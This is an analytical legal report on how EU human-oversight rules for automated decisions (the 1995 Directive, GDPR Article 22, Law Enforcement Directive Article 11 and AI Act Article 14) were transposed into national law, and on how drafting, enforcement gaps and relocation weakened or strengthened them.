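# How national implementation changes the meaning of EU human-oversight rules

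## What human-oversight rules are and how EU law becomes national practice

A human-oversight rule is a legal requirement that a person take part in, be able to review, or be able to stop what an automated system decides or does. The European Union has had such rules since 1995, when a data protection directive gave people a right not to face certain decisions made by computer alone. Later EU laws on personal data, policing and artificial intelligence contain similar rules. Most are a few abstract words long, and national parliaments, regulators and courts have had to work out what they require a person to do in practice.

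In a hypothetical case, a woman applies for housing benefit. Software at the benefits office gives her claim a fraud-risk score of 83 out of 100 and recommends refusal. An official opens the file, sees the score and clicks "confirm" eight seconds later. The refusal letter carries his name, but the case raises the question of whether a person made the decision.

On paper, the official's approval counts as human oversight. The European Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI used almost the same situation to illustrate good oversight. It proposed that only a human should be able to reject an application for social security benefits, so that the machine's output has no effect until someone has reviewed and validated it (Lazcoz and de Hert, 2022, *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems*). Here the official validated the output, but it is unclear whether he reviewed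 it.

The answer determines which rights the woman has. EU data protection law has special rules for solely automated decisions, meaning those reached without real human involvement. If eight seconds count as real involvement, those rules do not apply and she has only the ordinary routes of appeal. If the click was a nominal review, a human step that exists on paper but does not affect outcomes, there is a good argument that the decision was solely automated and the rules apply.

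Governments have relied on this ambiguity. *When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024) describes a tool that the UK Home Office used between 2015 and 2020 to sort visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality. Officers then gave more scrutiny to applicants rated as higher risk. When two civil society organisations challenged the tool, the Home Office replied that it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them", and then withdrew it before a court could hear the case. The risk-scoring system in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal also did not take the decisions, but thousands of families still went into debt and the authorities took more than a thousand children from their homes.

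In 1992, the Commission warned that a computer's result looks objective and that a human decision-maker "may attach too much weight" to it (Djeffal, 2020, *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*). This fairly describes the official in the benefits office. Yet the rule that EU legislators adopted three years later covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so on a literal reading it does not cover his decisions.

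### The four texts side by side

Four provisions matter most. The earliest is Article 15 of the 1995 Directive (*Directive 95/46/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council*). Its successor, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since 2018 and is reprinted in full by Lazcoz and de Hert. Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive (LED), reproduced in *CHAPTER II Principles* (2020) on the UK government's legislation site, governs police and criminal justice authorities. Article 14 of the AI Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including those public authorities use to judge eligibility for benefits.

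| Provision | Who must act | Operative words | Where a human comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 15, 1995 Directive | Member states | A decision "based solely on automated processing of data intended to evaluate certain personal aspects"; safeguards "such as arrangements allowing him to put his point of view" | Nowhere by name; the word "solely" implies one |
| Article 22, GDPR | The organisation using the data | A decision "based solely on automated processing, including profiling"; "the right to obtain human intervention" | Before the decision, or on request afterwards |
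| Article 11, LED | Member states | Such decisions "to be prohibited unless authorised by Union or Member State law"; "at least the right to obtain human intervention" | Before the decision, or on request afterwards |
| Article 14, AI Act | The provider, who develops the system or puts it on the market | Systems that "can be effectively overseen by natural persons", who can "disregard, override or reverse the output" | While the system is in use |

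The oldest text gives people a right not to be subject to a certain kind of decision, with exceptions for contracts and for decisions that a law authorises. It gives the chance to put one's point of view as an example of a safeguard, but does not mention a human decision-maker. A member state could have satisfied this wording just by letting people submit comments. Only the GDPR and the LED name human intervention, the data protection term for a person at the controller reconsidering an automated decision.

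The texts do not settle who the human must be. The intervention must come "on the part of the controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. So the benefits office must supply someone, but the wording allows either a trainee or the head of department. Article 14 refers to the people "to whom human oversight is assigned" and leaves their competence mostly to a separate duty on deployers, the organisations that use the system.

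Lazcoz and de Hert distinguish two kinds of human involvement by their timing. A human in the loop acts before the decision takes effect, while a human out of the loop steps in only when the affected person asks. Article 22 GDPR contains both arrangements. Under its first paragraph, a decision made without a human is in principle unlawful, so organisations have a reason to involve one beforehand. Its third paragraph covers automated decisions that are lawful because of a contract or explicit consent, and gives the affected person the right to ask for a human afterwards.

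There is a gap between the two where EU or national law authorises the automated decision, because the GDPR then requires only "suitable measures" and does not guarantee human intervention. The LED is stricter, since a law that authorises automated decisions by the police must provide for at least human intervention. Benefits offices act under statute, so if the woman's country had authorised automated refusals, her access to a human would depend on which measures its parliament considered suitable.

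Article 14 is the only one of the four provisions that deals with what the overseer knows. It requires that the people in charge be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and interpret its output correctly. It is also the only one that spells out a power to override, though all of its listed requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate". The GDPR gives the affected person a right to contest the decision, which presupposes that somebody can change it, but it does not say that the human who intervenes must have that power. None of the four provisions mentions time, so an eight-second review would not breach the express wording of any of them.

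Guidance has narrowed these gaps but not closed them. The Article 29 Working Party, which brought together the EU's data protection regulators before 2018, advised organisations with no legal ground for full automation that they could still proceed by "significantly increasing the level of human intervention". The passage is reproduced in the guidelines of PANELFIT, an EU-funded research project. Scholars disagree about what to measure when judging whether human intervention is significant. Djeffal reports that some look at the reviewer's qualifications and others at the reviewer's actual influence on the result, while an opposing camp holds the human responsible, and so treats the decision as human, even where the involvement was a formality.

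### From Brussels to the benefits office

The wording of the provisions indicates a difference in legal form. The 1995 Directive and the LED set out what "Member States shall" do. In the GDPR, the data subject (the person the data are about) "shall have the right", and in the AI Act, high-risk systems "shall be designed and developed" in a certain way.

A directive binds member states to a result, which each state must write into its own law (transposition). A regulation applies directly, so a claimant in Riga or Lisbon can cite Article 22 GDPR itself, whatever her parliament has enacted. Djeffal notes that very few states had any rule on automated decisions before the 1995 Directive (the idea came from a French law of 1978), and that the Directive led every member state to adopt one.

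The 1995 Directive allowed for differences between these national rules. One recital, part of the law's explanatory preamble, stated that the level of protection "must be equivalent in all Member States". Under the next, states had a "margin for manoeuvre" and "disparities could arise". Equivalence and national discretion are hard to reconcile, and Article 5 favoured discretion by requiring states to "determine more precisely" when processing is lawful.

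The rule then goes through several national institutions. The national parliament passes a statute, a supervisory authority (the national body that enforces data protection law) monitors compliance, and courts hear complaints about breaches. The benefits office buys software, writes a work instruction and sets a target for files per hour. That target probably affects how long the official looks at the screen more than any other step.

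The 1995 Directive tied nearly every step in this process to the national text. Under Article 28, the authority monitored "the provisions adopted by the Member States". Article 22 let people go to court over rights "guaranteed" by national law, and Article 24 required states to set sanctions for infringing the provisions they adopted. So when a parliament dropped a word from the EU text, the authority and the courts started from a statute without it.

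EU law offers three remedies when national law departs from a directive. National courts must interpret national law in line with the directive as far as they can. People can sometimes rely on a clear and precise provision of the directive against a public body, though not against a private company. The Commission can also take legal action against a member state for breaching EU law, which is called an infringement procedure. All three remedies work better when the directive's wording is precise.

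A regulation leaves fewer steps between EU law and national practice, but some remain. Some regulations contain opening clauses, which let national law add to, specify or depart from the regulation. One example is the GDPR's exception for decisions authorised by law. Lazcoz and de Hert point out that member states using this exception have chosen different safeguards and allowed different amounts of extra automation. Article 14 of the AI Act has a narrower opening clause, on double-checking biometric identifications.

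National institutions matter even where the text leaves states no choice. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amends the AI Act, cites the late preparation of technical standards and delays in establishing national governance frameworks as reasons for the change. It leaves the wording of Article 14 unchanged but empowers the Commission to limit the Act's requirements, including those on oversight, for some products that other EU law already covers to an equivalent standard.

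The official in the example does not work under Article 14 yet either. The obligations for the Act's listed high-risk uses start on 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator. The GDPR is also under revision. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The next day, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that three-way talks with the Parliament and the Commission would follow. As of early December 2026, the provisions in the table are in force with the wording shown, except Article 15 of the 1995 Directive, which the GDPR replaced in 2018.

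### What can happen to the words on the way

Suppose an EU directive requires states to provide "the right to obtain human intervention". National law can treat that phrase in four ways. The examples are all invented.

*Copy-out* is transposition that repeats the directive's words without adding anything. In a hypothetical example, a national act grants "the right to obtain human intervention", and no other statute, guideline or judgment explains the phrase.

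*Omission* is transposition that leaves out a required element. For example, a hypothetical national act allows automated refusals as long as the office sends a written notice, but does not give people the right to reach a human.

*Relocation* leaves the content of the rule to another national law, which may not supply it. In a hypothetical example, a national act permits automated decisions "where the law governing the benefit provides safeguards", but the housing benefit law was written before the office had computers and contains no safeguards for automated decisions.

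*Elaboration* makes the abstract duty more exact in statute, guidance or case law. For example, a hypothetical national act gives the claimant ten days to request a fresh review by a caseworker who did not handle the original file, must read the supporting documents and can grant the benefit.

A single statute can do several of these at once, copying one paragraph of an article and relocating the next. A copied phrase stops being a copy-out once a regulator or court specifies what it means, so the text of the statute alone is poor evidence of what a rule means in a given country.

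### When a rule loses or gains meaning

A test of how national implementation changes the meaning of an EU human-oversight rule should cover whether the person affected, or the official handling the case, could tell from the national rule what the human must do, and whether anyone can enforce it. A national rule has lost meaning if it is less clear or less enforceable than the EU text it implements, and gained meaning if it is more so.

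If a country elaborates on the EU rule, the woman knows that a second caseworker must read her documents, and she can complain if nobody did. If the country omits part of the rule, she loses some of its protection. If it copies the rule word for word, she can quote her right to the official, but neither of them can tell what should happen next. If it moves the rule to another law, her position is unclear until someone reads that law.

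Enforcement depends on details that are easy to miss when comparing statutes. Commentators have argued for years over whether Article 22 GDPR is a prohibition, which binds organisations whether or not anyone complains, or a right that a person must invoke. The Working Party read it as a prohibition. Djeffal observes that if it is only a right, organisations face much less risk of legal action, and some may take the chance that nobody will invoke it. Lazcoz and de Hert add that, under either reading, when a human is involved in a decision, the affected person has no right to learn about that human's role. Someone could receive a letter with an official's name on it and never learn that the official spent eight seconds on the case. Unless the office keeps logs and a regulator asks for them, nobody else will find out either.

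The test measures whether a duty is clear and enforceable, not whether it is demanding. For example, a country could define human intervention as a countersignature by any member of staff. Every official would understand that rule and a court could enforce it, but it would protect almost nobody.

For the same reason, divergence between countries should not be used as a measure of weak protection. One state could require a hearing in person and another a written re-examination within ten days, and both could protect the claimant well. All member states could also have the same ineffective rule. The 1995 Directive may have come closer to that than its critics usually notice. Every state had a provision on automated decisions, yet Lazcoz and de Hert, drawing on earlier scholarship, describe Article 15 as "rarely enforced, poorly understood and easily circumvented". The Directive's recitals treat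 differences between national laws mainly as an obstacle to moving data across borders. Such differences do raise costs for companies operating in several countries, but removing them would not in itself help someone whose benefit claim an official has just refused in eight seconds.

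## How member states transposed the 1995 rule on automated decisions

The rule on automated decisions began in 1978 as a prohibition in one country. It lost much of its force during drafting in Brussels, and by the time it reached national parliaments across the EU for transposition, it was a right with exceptions.

### From the French act to Article 15

A news report revealed that the French government wanted to connect all the data it held on each citizen through a single identifier, in a system called SAFARI. The scandal and the debate that followed led to the data protection act of 1978. Legislators were less immediately worried about automated decisions. According to Djeffal, they looked at "crime coefficients" in the United States and warned of a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer", while admitting that human decisions could be fallible too.

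The government's 1976 bill barred courts and public authorities from judging someone's conduct solely on the basis of automated processing. Parliament extended the ban to private bodies and tightened it for courts, which could not use an automated profile even as one basis among several. It also narrowed the ban from any automated processing of information to processing that described a person's profile or personality. Some form of that limit stayed in the European rule until the GDPR.

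The European Commission's 1990 proposal for a data protection directive kept the subject matter of the French rule but changed its form, requiring member states to grant each person a right not to be subject to such decisions. It also dropped the stricter rule for courts. The Commission reasoned that people lose their influence over institutions that decide solely on the basis of a "data shadow" (proposal quoted in Bygrave 2000, *Minding the machine*).

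The European Parliament wanted exceptions, including one for people who had consented. In return it wanted people to have a right to learn of and challenge "the information and arguments used" against them. In its amended proposal of October 1992, the Commission accepted exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by law, but it rejected the consent exception and left the right to challenge out of the article. Article 12 of the final Directive contained a weaker version of that right, a right to know the logic behind an automated decision.

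The Commission, quoted by Bygrave, warned in its commentary on the 1992 draft against giving a machine's result "too much weight". It feared that human decision-makers would end up "abdicating" their responsibilities. The draft addressed this concern poorly because it covered only decisions based "solely" on automated processing.

In its commentary on the draft, the Commission partly explained what "solely" meant. Data processing could assist a decision, but "human judgement must have its place". An employer could not reject an applicant solely on the result of a computerised psychological test. A bank could lend automatically to people with good scores, but had to protect the interests of those with bad ones, for example by delaying its final answer until someone had made a "flesh and blood" study of the case. The Commission also described what the rule "prohibited", although the draft granted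 a right. None of this was in the article, so national drafters received the word "solely" without the explanation.

| Text | Form | Decisions covered | Exceptions | Protection for the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French act, 1978 | Prohibition | Judgements of conduct based solely on an automated profile (for courts, based on one at all) | None in the provision | A right to know and dispute the data and logic |
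| Commission draft, 1990 | Right | Assessments of conduct with an automated profile as "sole basis" | None | None in the provision |
| Commission draft, 1992 | Right | Decisions "adversely affecting" the person, based solely on a personality profile | Contract; authorisation by law | For contracts, safeguards that must include a chance to defend one's point of view |
| Article 15, 1995 | Right | Decisions with legal or significant effects, based solely on processing meant to evaluate "certain personal aspects" | Contract; authorisation by law | For contracts, "suitable measures", with a chance to put one's point of view as an example |

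The last change in the table concerns the safeguards for contracts. In the 1992 draft, these "must include arrangements allowing him to defend his point of view". The Council replaced "must include" with "such as" in its common position of 1995, and the final text replaced "defend" with "put". The arrangements were now only an example of a safeguard, so a member state that left them out could argue that it had omitted nothing the directive required.

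### What Article 15 left open

Bygrave compares the right in Article 15 to a house of cards because it fails if any of its four conditions is not met. There must be a decision, the decision must have legal or significant effects, it must rest solely on automated processing, and the processing must evaluate certain personal aspects. The recitals and drafting papers do little to clarify these conditions.

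The word "right" gave national parliaments a choice. On Bygrave's reading, a parliament could comply by letting people object to automated decisions, which would stand if nobody objected, or by prohibiting such decisions outright, subject to the exceptions. This choice may matter more than any other for the housing benefit claimant in the earlier example, because she cannot object to automation she does not know about. Even if she did object, she might not gain much. Bygrave thinks the organisation would have to critically review the factors behind the decision, but would not have to change or add to them.

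If "solely" were read strictly, the article would cover no decisions, since people write the programs and no decision is wholly automated. Bygrave therefore proposes a relative reading, under which a decision is solely automated if nobody really influences the outcome, even if it formally carries a person's name. The test is whether someone "actively assessed" the computer's result before it became official. The official who clicked "confirm" after eight seconds would probably fail this test. But the test does not appear in the Directive, and a benefits office could have defended a more literal reading.

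Whether a decision "significantly affects" a person depends partly, but not solely, on that person's own perception. Bygrave doubts that the effect must be financial, and suggests that the insult of being judged by a machine might be enough in some circumstances. A decision can also qualify if it leaves the person's situation unchanged, as when no applicant gets a job after a psychometric test. Purely beneficial decisions almost certainly do not qualify. The benefit refusal is an easy case because it determines a legal entitlement.

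The phrase "certain personal aspects" is harder to apply to a benefits office. The Directive's examples are performance at work, creditworthiness, reliability and conduct, from which Bygrave infers that the data must bear on a person's character. A bank's automated analysis of payment history evaluates character, but a cash machine refusing a withdrawal from an empty account does not. A pension decision based only on income and assets falls between the two, and Bygrave finds solid grounds for applying Article 15 to it but no obvious answer. A housing benefit claimant could therefore fall inside the rule if software refused her for a high fraud-risk score and outside it if software refused her for excess income, even though the two refusal letters might look the same.

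The safeguards are the weakest part of the rule. A chance to give one's point of view means little if nobody reads it, so Bygrave presumes that those responsible for the decision must receive it and take it into account before the decision is final. The text doesn't expressly require any of this. It also drops the safeguards where the organisation grants a request for a contract, on the assumption that people who get what they asked for have nothing to complain about. Bygrave's counterexample is an applicant who gets a loan from a program that ignores part of their circumstances and offers worse terms than a full assessment would have produced. The applicant may never find out that a better loan was available.

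### What national laws did with each element

Spain and Portugal were two of the few countries with a comparable rule before the Directive. Portugal replaced its data protection act in 1998, and Spain replaced its own in 1999. The European Commission's *First report on the implementation of the Data Protection Directive (95/46/EC)* (2003) records that France notified its existing 1978 act as its transposition and promised a new law, which it had still not adopted when the report appeared.

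Outside the courts, the French act barred public bodies and private organisations from basing any decision "involving an appraisal of human conduct" solely on automated processing that describes a person's "profile or personality". Like Article 15, it covered only decisions based "solely" on such processing, but it set a prohibition rather than a right and had no threshold of significance. It also lacked the exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by law, although Article 15 required member states to provide for both. This report classes that as an omission, though it left people with more protection on paper. Section 3 was more exact than Article 15 about what the affected person could do, entitling anyone "to know and to dispute the data and logic used in automatic processing" when an organisation relied on the results against them. This report classes that as elaboration,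 although the act predated the directive by seventeen years.

Belgium and Norway interpreted the ambiguous word "right" in Article 15 in opposite ways. Article 12bis, which Belgium added to its data protection law in 1998, prohibited the decisions that Article 15 describes. Section 25 of Norway's Personal Data Act gave people a right that they had to exercise. (Norway is outside the EU but applies much of its law through the European Economic Area.) Bygrave treats both approaches as permissible. Norway's is close to copy-out because it kept the Directive's form and left it to the individual to act. Belgium's is elaboration because it imposed a duty on organisations before anyone complained. An automated refusal covered by these rules was therefore unlawful in Belgium unless an exception applied, while in Norway it stood until the person objected.

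Official reports that preceded the national statutes also explained the phrase "certain personal aspects" to some extent. A 1997 Danish report took the view that a cash machine's refusal falls outside the rule. A Norwegian report from the same year concluded that a pension decision based on income and assets also falls outside it, but acknowledged that the boundary was unclear. These reports helped lawyers, but an official or claimant who read only the statute would not have seen them.

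Article 15 allowed an automated decision "authorised by a law which also lays down measures" to protect the person. That law would usually be a benefits or tax statute rather than the data protection act, so member states had to go through those other statutes and add the safeguards. The Commission called this the second stage of implementation and found in 2003 that some member states had not begun it. Its evidence concerned similar exceptions for sensitive data, where some states had adopted no safeguards and existing ones were often unsatisfactory. The safeguards for automated decisions probably did not fare much better, given how little attention they received.

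National laws varied in the same way on other vague provisions of the Directive, as the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2012) shows. Most repeated the elements of the definition of consent, but France, Ireland, Romania and the United Kingdom left the definition out. Germany and Italy in principle required written consent. Belgium, Ireland and the United Kingdom planned further rules on when an organisation's interests outweigh a person's privacy, but had not adopted any by 2012.

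The wider comparison came from Douwe Korff, a legal scholar whom the Commission hired twice to compare national laws. His *Comparative summary of national laws* (2002) examined whether the laws diverged and whether the divergence obstructed the internal market. The later study covered the Czech Republic, Denmark, France, Germany, Greece and the United Kingdom, along with five jurisdictions outside Europe. *Comparative Chart* (2010) summarised that study's findings and listed fourteen issues with "major policy implications". The right not to face a fully automated decision was the only individual right on the list. The ranking combines the degree and lawfulness of divergence with its effects on data protection and trade, so it does not alone show how far national laws on automated decisions diverged.

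The Commission said surprisingly little about Article 15. The main text of its 2003 report discusses the provisions on applicable law, lawful processing, information, notification and transfers abroad, but not Article 15. The 2012 review of data subjects' rights goes from access, correction and deletion to notification without covering it. Austria, Sweden, Finland and the United Kingdom jointly submitted the most detailed proposals for amending the Directive, but they also concentrated on other articles.

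### What the Commission blamed and what it chose

The European Commission found in 2003 that national laws still differed too much. It called late transposition the "first and main shortcoming". Most states had notified their laws only in 2000 or 2001, and the Commission had taken five of them to court. It attributed other differences to incorrect transposition, where a state had gone beyond the Directive or fallen short of it. It found many others lawful because the Directive had left room for them.

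The difference between Belgium and Norway was lawful, so no legal action could have removed it. France's omission of the exceptions looks more like incorrect transposition. Correcting it would have meant allowing more automated decisions, so correct transposition does not always mean better protection.

The Commission decided not to amend the Directive. It argued that experience was too limited, that cooperation would work faster than new legislation, and that many of the amendments businesses wanted would have reduced protection. A comfortable majority of member states agreed. The Commission instead chose a work programme that ran to the end of 2004, with bilateral meetings about national laws and joint work by the supervisory authorities on enforcement and interpretation. It kept formal legal action in reserve. The Commission added that if states and authorities preferred cooperation to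 a text with fewer national choices, it was "up to them to show that it can work".

The Commission's plan was reasonable for the problems people had complained about. It gave priority to clear breaches and to differences that caused difficulties in the internal market, and multinational companies could easily point to notification forms that varied between countries. A claimant who never learned that software had refused her benefit would not have taken part in a consultation. Only one consumer organisation submitted a position paper.

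### Why the meaning stayed unsettled

The European Commission reported in 2012 that people in many member states "very rarely" went to court over data protection of any kind. It pointed to lack of information, the risk of having to pay costs if they lost, and damage that was often small. In the United Kingdom, claimants could get compensation for non-material harm only if they also proved material damage. The insult of being judged by a machine, which Bygrave thought might bring a decision within Article 15, would not by itself have entitled a claimant to compensation there.

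Supervisory authorities did not fill the gap. In 2003 the Commission reported that they had few resources and gave enforcement a low priority, that organisations complied patchily because the risk of getting caught seemed low, and that individuals knew little about their rights. Its evidence was partly anecdotal, but most of the organisations that answered its online questionnaire either kept no figures on requests for access to personal data or had received fewer than ten in 2001. The respondents were self-selected, so this is only weak evidence. Access requests matter here because they were how people could find out the logic of an automated decision.

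Penalties also varied. By 2012 the maximum fines ranged from €290 in Lithuania to €601,000 in Spain. Some authorities imposed no administrative fines, including Belgium's, which could not fine an organisation for ignoring the rule even though the Belgian statute contained one of the clearer versions of it.

All of this weakened Article 15, and so did its drafting. The EU's Court of Justice normally interprets a directive when a national court sends it a question, which requires someone to sue first. A lawyer for the housing benefit claimant would have had to prove that every condition in Article 15 was met, with hardly any authoritative guidance, to win what might be no more than a second look at the decision. Most lawyers would probably have recommended an ordinary benefits appeal. The courts therefore had few occasions to say what "solely" meant, and that uncertainty gave later claimants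 another reason not to sue. The dispute over whether the rule was a right or a prohibition carried over from the Directive to Article 22 GDPR. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026) explains that the Court did not settle it for that article until 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA.

### How divergence became an argument for a regulation

The European Commission's *Follow-up of the Work Programme* (2007) described the differences between national laws as a natural result of the Directive's broad wording, and no greater than in other fields. The Commission thought they did not "pose a real problem to the internal market", and it did not treat them as a reason to abandon the Directive straight away.

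The European Commission (2010) reported that insufficient harmonisation was one of the main recurrent concerns of stakeholders, particularly multinational companies. In January 2012 the Commission (2012) found "considerable divergence" and warned that an organisation might have to deal with 27 different national laws. It proposed replacing the Directive with a regulation.

It is not clear that national laws had moved further apart since the 2003 review. That review covered fifteen member states and there were now 27, so a company operating across the whole EU faced more laws even if each had stayed the same. The Treaty of Lisbon had also given the EU a new legal basis for data protection legislation. The argument from fragmentation was mostly about costs and legal certainty for organisations. Individuals' difficulty in controlling their data appeared as a separate problem.

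The proposal replaced the national texts on automated decisions and named "the right to obtain human intervention" as an example of a safeguard, which Article 15 had never done. The final GDPR made it a minimum safeguard for decisions based on contract or consent. Mendoza and Bygrave, in *The Right Not to be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, judge the new article stronger on its face than the old one. The Commission had also asked for the power to specify suitable safeguards itself, which would have left national parliaments much less say over them. The legislators removed this power and kept the exception for decisions that national law authorises. The Commission's January 2012 package also contained a separate directive for police and criminal justice authorities.

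## How police and passenger-data directives on human review were transposed

The police directive in that package became the LED, which the EU adopted in April 2016 on the same day as the GDPR. Most organisations moved to a regulation, but police forces and prosecutors stayed under a directive, so national parliaments had to write a European rule on automated decisions into their own statutes for a second time. According to the European Commission's *First report on application and functioning* (2022), a directive suited the field because police work is sensitive and national criminal laws are complex.

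### What Article 11 requires

Article 11 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/680* (2016) begins by requiring member states to ban decisions based solely on automated processing, including profiling, that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. For the police, this makes the rule a prohibition rather than a right that people must invoke, which settles a question that Belgium and Norway had answered in opposite ways.

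Suppose a police force installs face-matching cameras at a football stadium. Whenever the software recognises someone on a list of suspected hooligans, it emails them a one-year stadium ban without anyone at the police checking the match first. The ban has an adverse legal effect, so Article 11 prohibits it unless EU or national law authorises such decisions. The GDPR allows some automated decisions based on consent or contract, but Article 11 has no exception for either.

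The authorising law must also provide appropriate safeguards, including at least the right to obtain human intervention on the part of the controller. The directive leaves the other safeguards to the legislator. In the example, the stadium law would have to let a fan ask a police officer to reconsider, though Article 11 does not specify what evidence the officer must look at.

Face-matching uses biometric data, which the LED treats as sensitive, as it does data on health, ethnicity and similar matters. Automated decisions may rely on sensitive data only if suitable measures protect the person's rights. The directive also bans profiling that leads to discrimination on the basis of such data, even when national law authorises the decision.

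The right to human intervention is part of the exception, and this affects how a parliament can transpose it. A parliament can put the right into its general data protection act, so that it covers every automated decision that any later law authorises. Or it can enact only the requirement that automated decisions have a legal basis, and leave the right to specific laws, such as those on stadiums, prisons and road traffic. This second approach, relocation, complies with the directive only if each of those laws contains the right, and the people who draft a stadium law may not consult Article 11.

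### What national laws kept and what they dropped

Member states had until 6 May 2018 to transpose the LED. The Article 29 Working Party published an opinion on key issues in the directive on 29 November 2017, little more than five months before the deadline. Two thirds of member states missed it, and most of these adopted their laws by 2019, after the Commission had begun infringement procedures.

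The European Commission then checked the content of the national laws and published its findings in July 2022. Every member state had prohibited solely automated decisions unless a law authorises them. Most had also restricted the use of sensitive data and banned discriminatory profiling. But some national laws did not refer to appropriate safeguards for authorised decisions, and not all member states provided the right to human intervention.

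Parliaments reliably copied the prohibition in Article 11, but some omitted its only words providing for human intervention. Under the 1995 Directive, they could have defended this omission by arguing that the safeguard was only an example, but the words "at least" in Article 11 rule out that defence.

How much harm this omission has done depends on how many national laws authorise automated police decisions, and the Commission gives no count. If a state has no such laws, the prohibition applies without exceptions and the missing right to human review harms nobody yet. The omission would matter if a parliament allowed, for example, automated stadium bans. Lawmakers would find no reminder in the state's data protection act to require human review, and a fan who read the act would find no right to it.

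The Commission does not name the states in this passage, though it mentions elsewhere that its case against Greece includes the safeguards in Article 11. It had help from an outside contractor, probably in the form of a transposition study by Tipik Legal and Milieu Consulting. The European Commission's web page *Publications on the Law Enforcement Directive (LED)* (2024) lists that study with the date March 2023.

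The Commission found that parliaments also left the details of other LED provisions to be settled elsewhere. The directive requires time limits for deleting personal data or reviewing the need to keep them. Most national data protection acts repeated this general requirement and left the actual limits to laws on particular authorities. In some states, the authority that held the data could set its own limits. The acts also often copied the directive's general language on when police may refuse people access to their data. The Commission warned that the police have discretion over when to refuse unless another law specifies the circumstances.

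Article 8 of the LED requires a legal basis for processing personal data, and many national acts closely followed its wording. The European Commission said explicitly that repeating the article was not enough. National law must specify which authority may process the data, for which public task and for what purpose. The Commission seems to have held Article 11 to a lower standard, since it only reports whether national laws contained the right to human intervention. A statute that merely repeated the directive's wording on that right would apparently have passed.

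### Where the missing right might be

*Shadow evaluation report of the Law Enforcement Directive (2016/680) implementation* (Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, Le Querrec and colleagues) criticises the Commission's 2022 review for not examining national laws on particular sectors, such as police acts. This is a serious gap for Article 11, because a parliament that moved the right to human intervention out of its data protection act would have put it in those laws. A police act may grant the right in a state that seems to lack it, or an older police law may conflict with a complete data protection act. The Commission's finding is therefore good evidence about the wording of data protection acts, but weaker evidence about whether someone with a stadium ban can obtain human intervention.

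It may also be unclear whether the LED applies. It covers authorities that process data to prevent, investigate or prosecute crime, or to carry out criminal penalties. The Commission found that some national laws extended this scope to purposes the directive does not list, such as public order. Some states instead listed the authorities covered, and a few exempted certain authorities or types of data. The scope matters because when national law authorises an automated decision, the LED guarantees human intervention and the GDPR does not. If a country treats stadium bans as an administrative matter outside the LED, its parliament could authorise automated bans without giving fans a right to human intervention.

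Even when an officer intervenes, an outsider may be unable to tell what the officer did. The LED requires police systems to log certain operations, including who consulted or disclosed data and why. Twelve states used an option to delay compliance for existing systems until May 2023. The Commission found that some national laws did not require logs for every type of operation, and that some left out required details such as the reason for consulting a file. Without such records, a supervisory authority would find it hard to tell whether an officer reconsidered a decision carefully or approved it within seconds.

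### What the 2026 evaluations add

The Commission had to submit its second report on the LED by 6 May 2026, according to SCL's *EDPB contributes to the LED evaluation and adopts recommendations* (2026). In late August 2026, the Commission's publications page still listed nothing newer than the 2023 transposition study. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA) presented preliminary findings from its own research to data protection authorities on 7 May. FRA (2026) said the full report would follow later in the year.

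European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil society groups that campaigns and litigates against police surveillance, commissioned the study by Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh and colleagues and announced the results on 20 May in its *Research study* (2026). The study covers Bulgaria, France, Germany, Greece and Slovenia. Hamburg represents Germany because German police law is regional. The researchers did most of their work in 2023 and 2024, and police secrecy limited what they could document.

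EDRi's most useful result here concerns Article 10, which allows police to process sensitive data only where strictly necessary. All five countries had copied the wording faithfully, including "strict necessity", but in practice the authorities' additional safeguards generally fell short of what the EU's Court of Justice requires. Article 11 was not one of the study's four topics, so the study offers only indirect evidence about human intervention. But if police practice did not change much after parliaments copied a fairly demanding test, there is little reason to expect more from copying the vaguer right to "human intervention". The finding that the wording was faithful is more credible because it does not serve EDRi's interest in finding fault with the police.

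Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh and colleagues also found that all five countries lacked a sufficiently detailed legal basis for what they call "big data" processing, and that the authorities were largely opaque about it. EDRi wants police to stop introducing new technology as "pilot projects" without a proper legal basis. If a pilot produced solely automated decisions with serious effects, Article 11 would prohibit them because no law would authorise them, but the people affected would have to find out about the pilot before they could challenge the decisions.

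The police can also avoid Article 11 by keeping an officer in the process. The EDRi study cites 2019 research by Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray, who found a "presumption to intervene" whenever the system reported a match in the London Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition trials. An officer still decided whether to stop someone, so on a literal reading the decision was not solely automated and the person had no right to review by a second human. On the relative reading that Bygrave proposed for the 1995 Directive, the decision would be solely automated unless the officer had actively assessed the match.

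The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national supervisory authorities and replaced the Article 29 Working Party, collected evidence from all 27 member states for the Commission's second report. According to the EDPB (2026), 19 authorities had found no significant transposition problems beyond those in the previous review. Several others described faults in their national laws, and four of these faults show how much transposition problems can vary.

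| Country | Fault that the national authority reported | Treatment of the EU text |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | A decree leaves retention periods and the conditions for exercising rights to secondary legislation, which does not yet exist | Relocation |
| Poland | The law contains no fines or reprimands, and no right to have the authority check data on a person's behalf | Omission |
| Czechia | The law does not set strict enough conditions for processing biometric data | Omission |
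| Netherlands | The law uses broad, overlapping purposes and more than 15 subcategories of data | Elaboration |

The last column applies this report's terms to the authorities' descriptions. Italy is the worst case of relocation because its rule depends on a text that nobody has adopted, and legislators are discussing whether to repeal the requirement to adopt it. The Dutch law shows that a rule can also lose meaning through elaboration. It contains far more detail than the directive, but the Dutch authority finds it complicated to apply. Czechia does not contradict the EDRi finding on Article 10, because it was not among the five countries studied.

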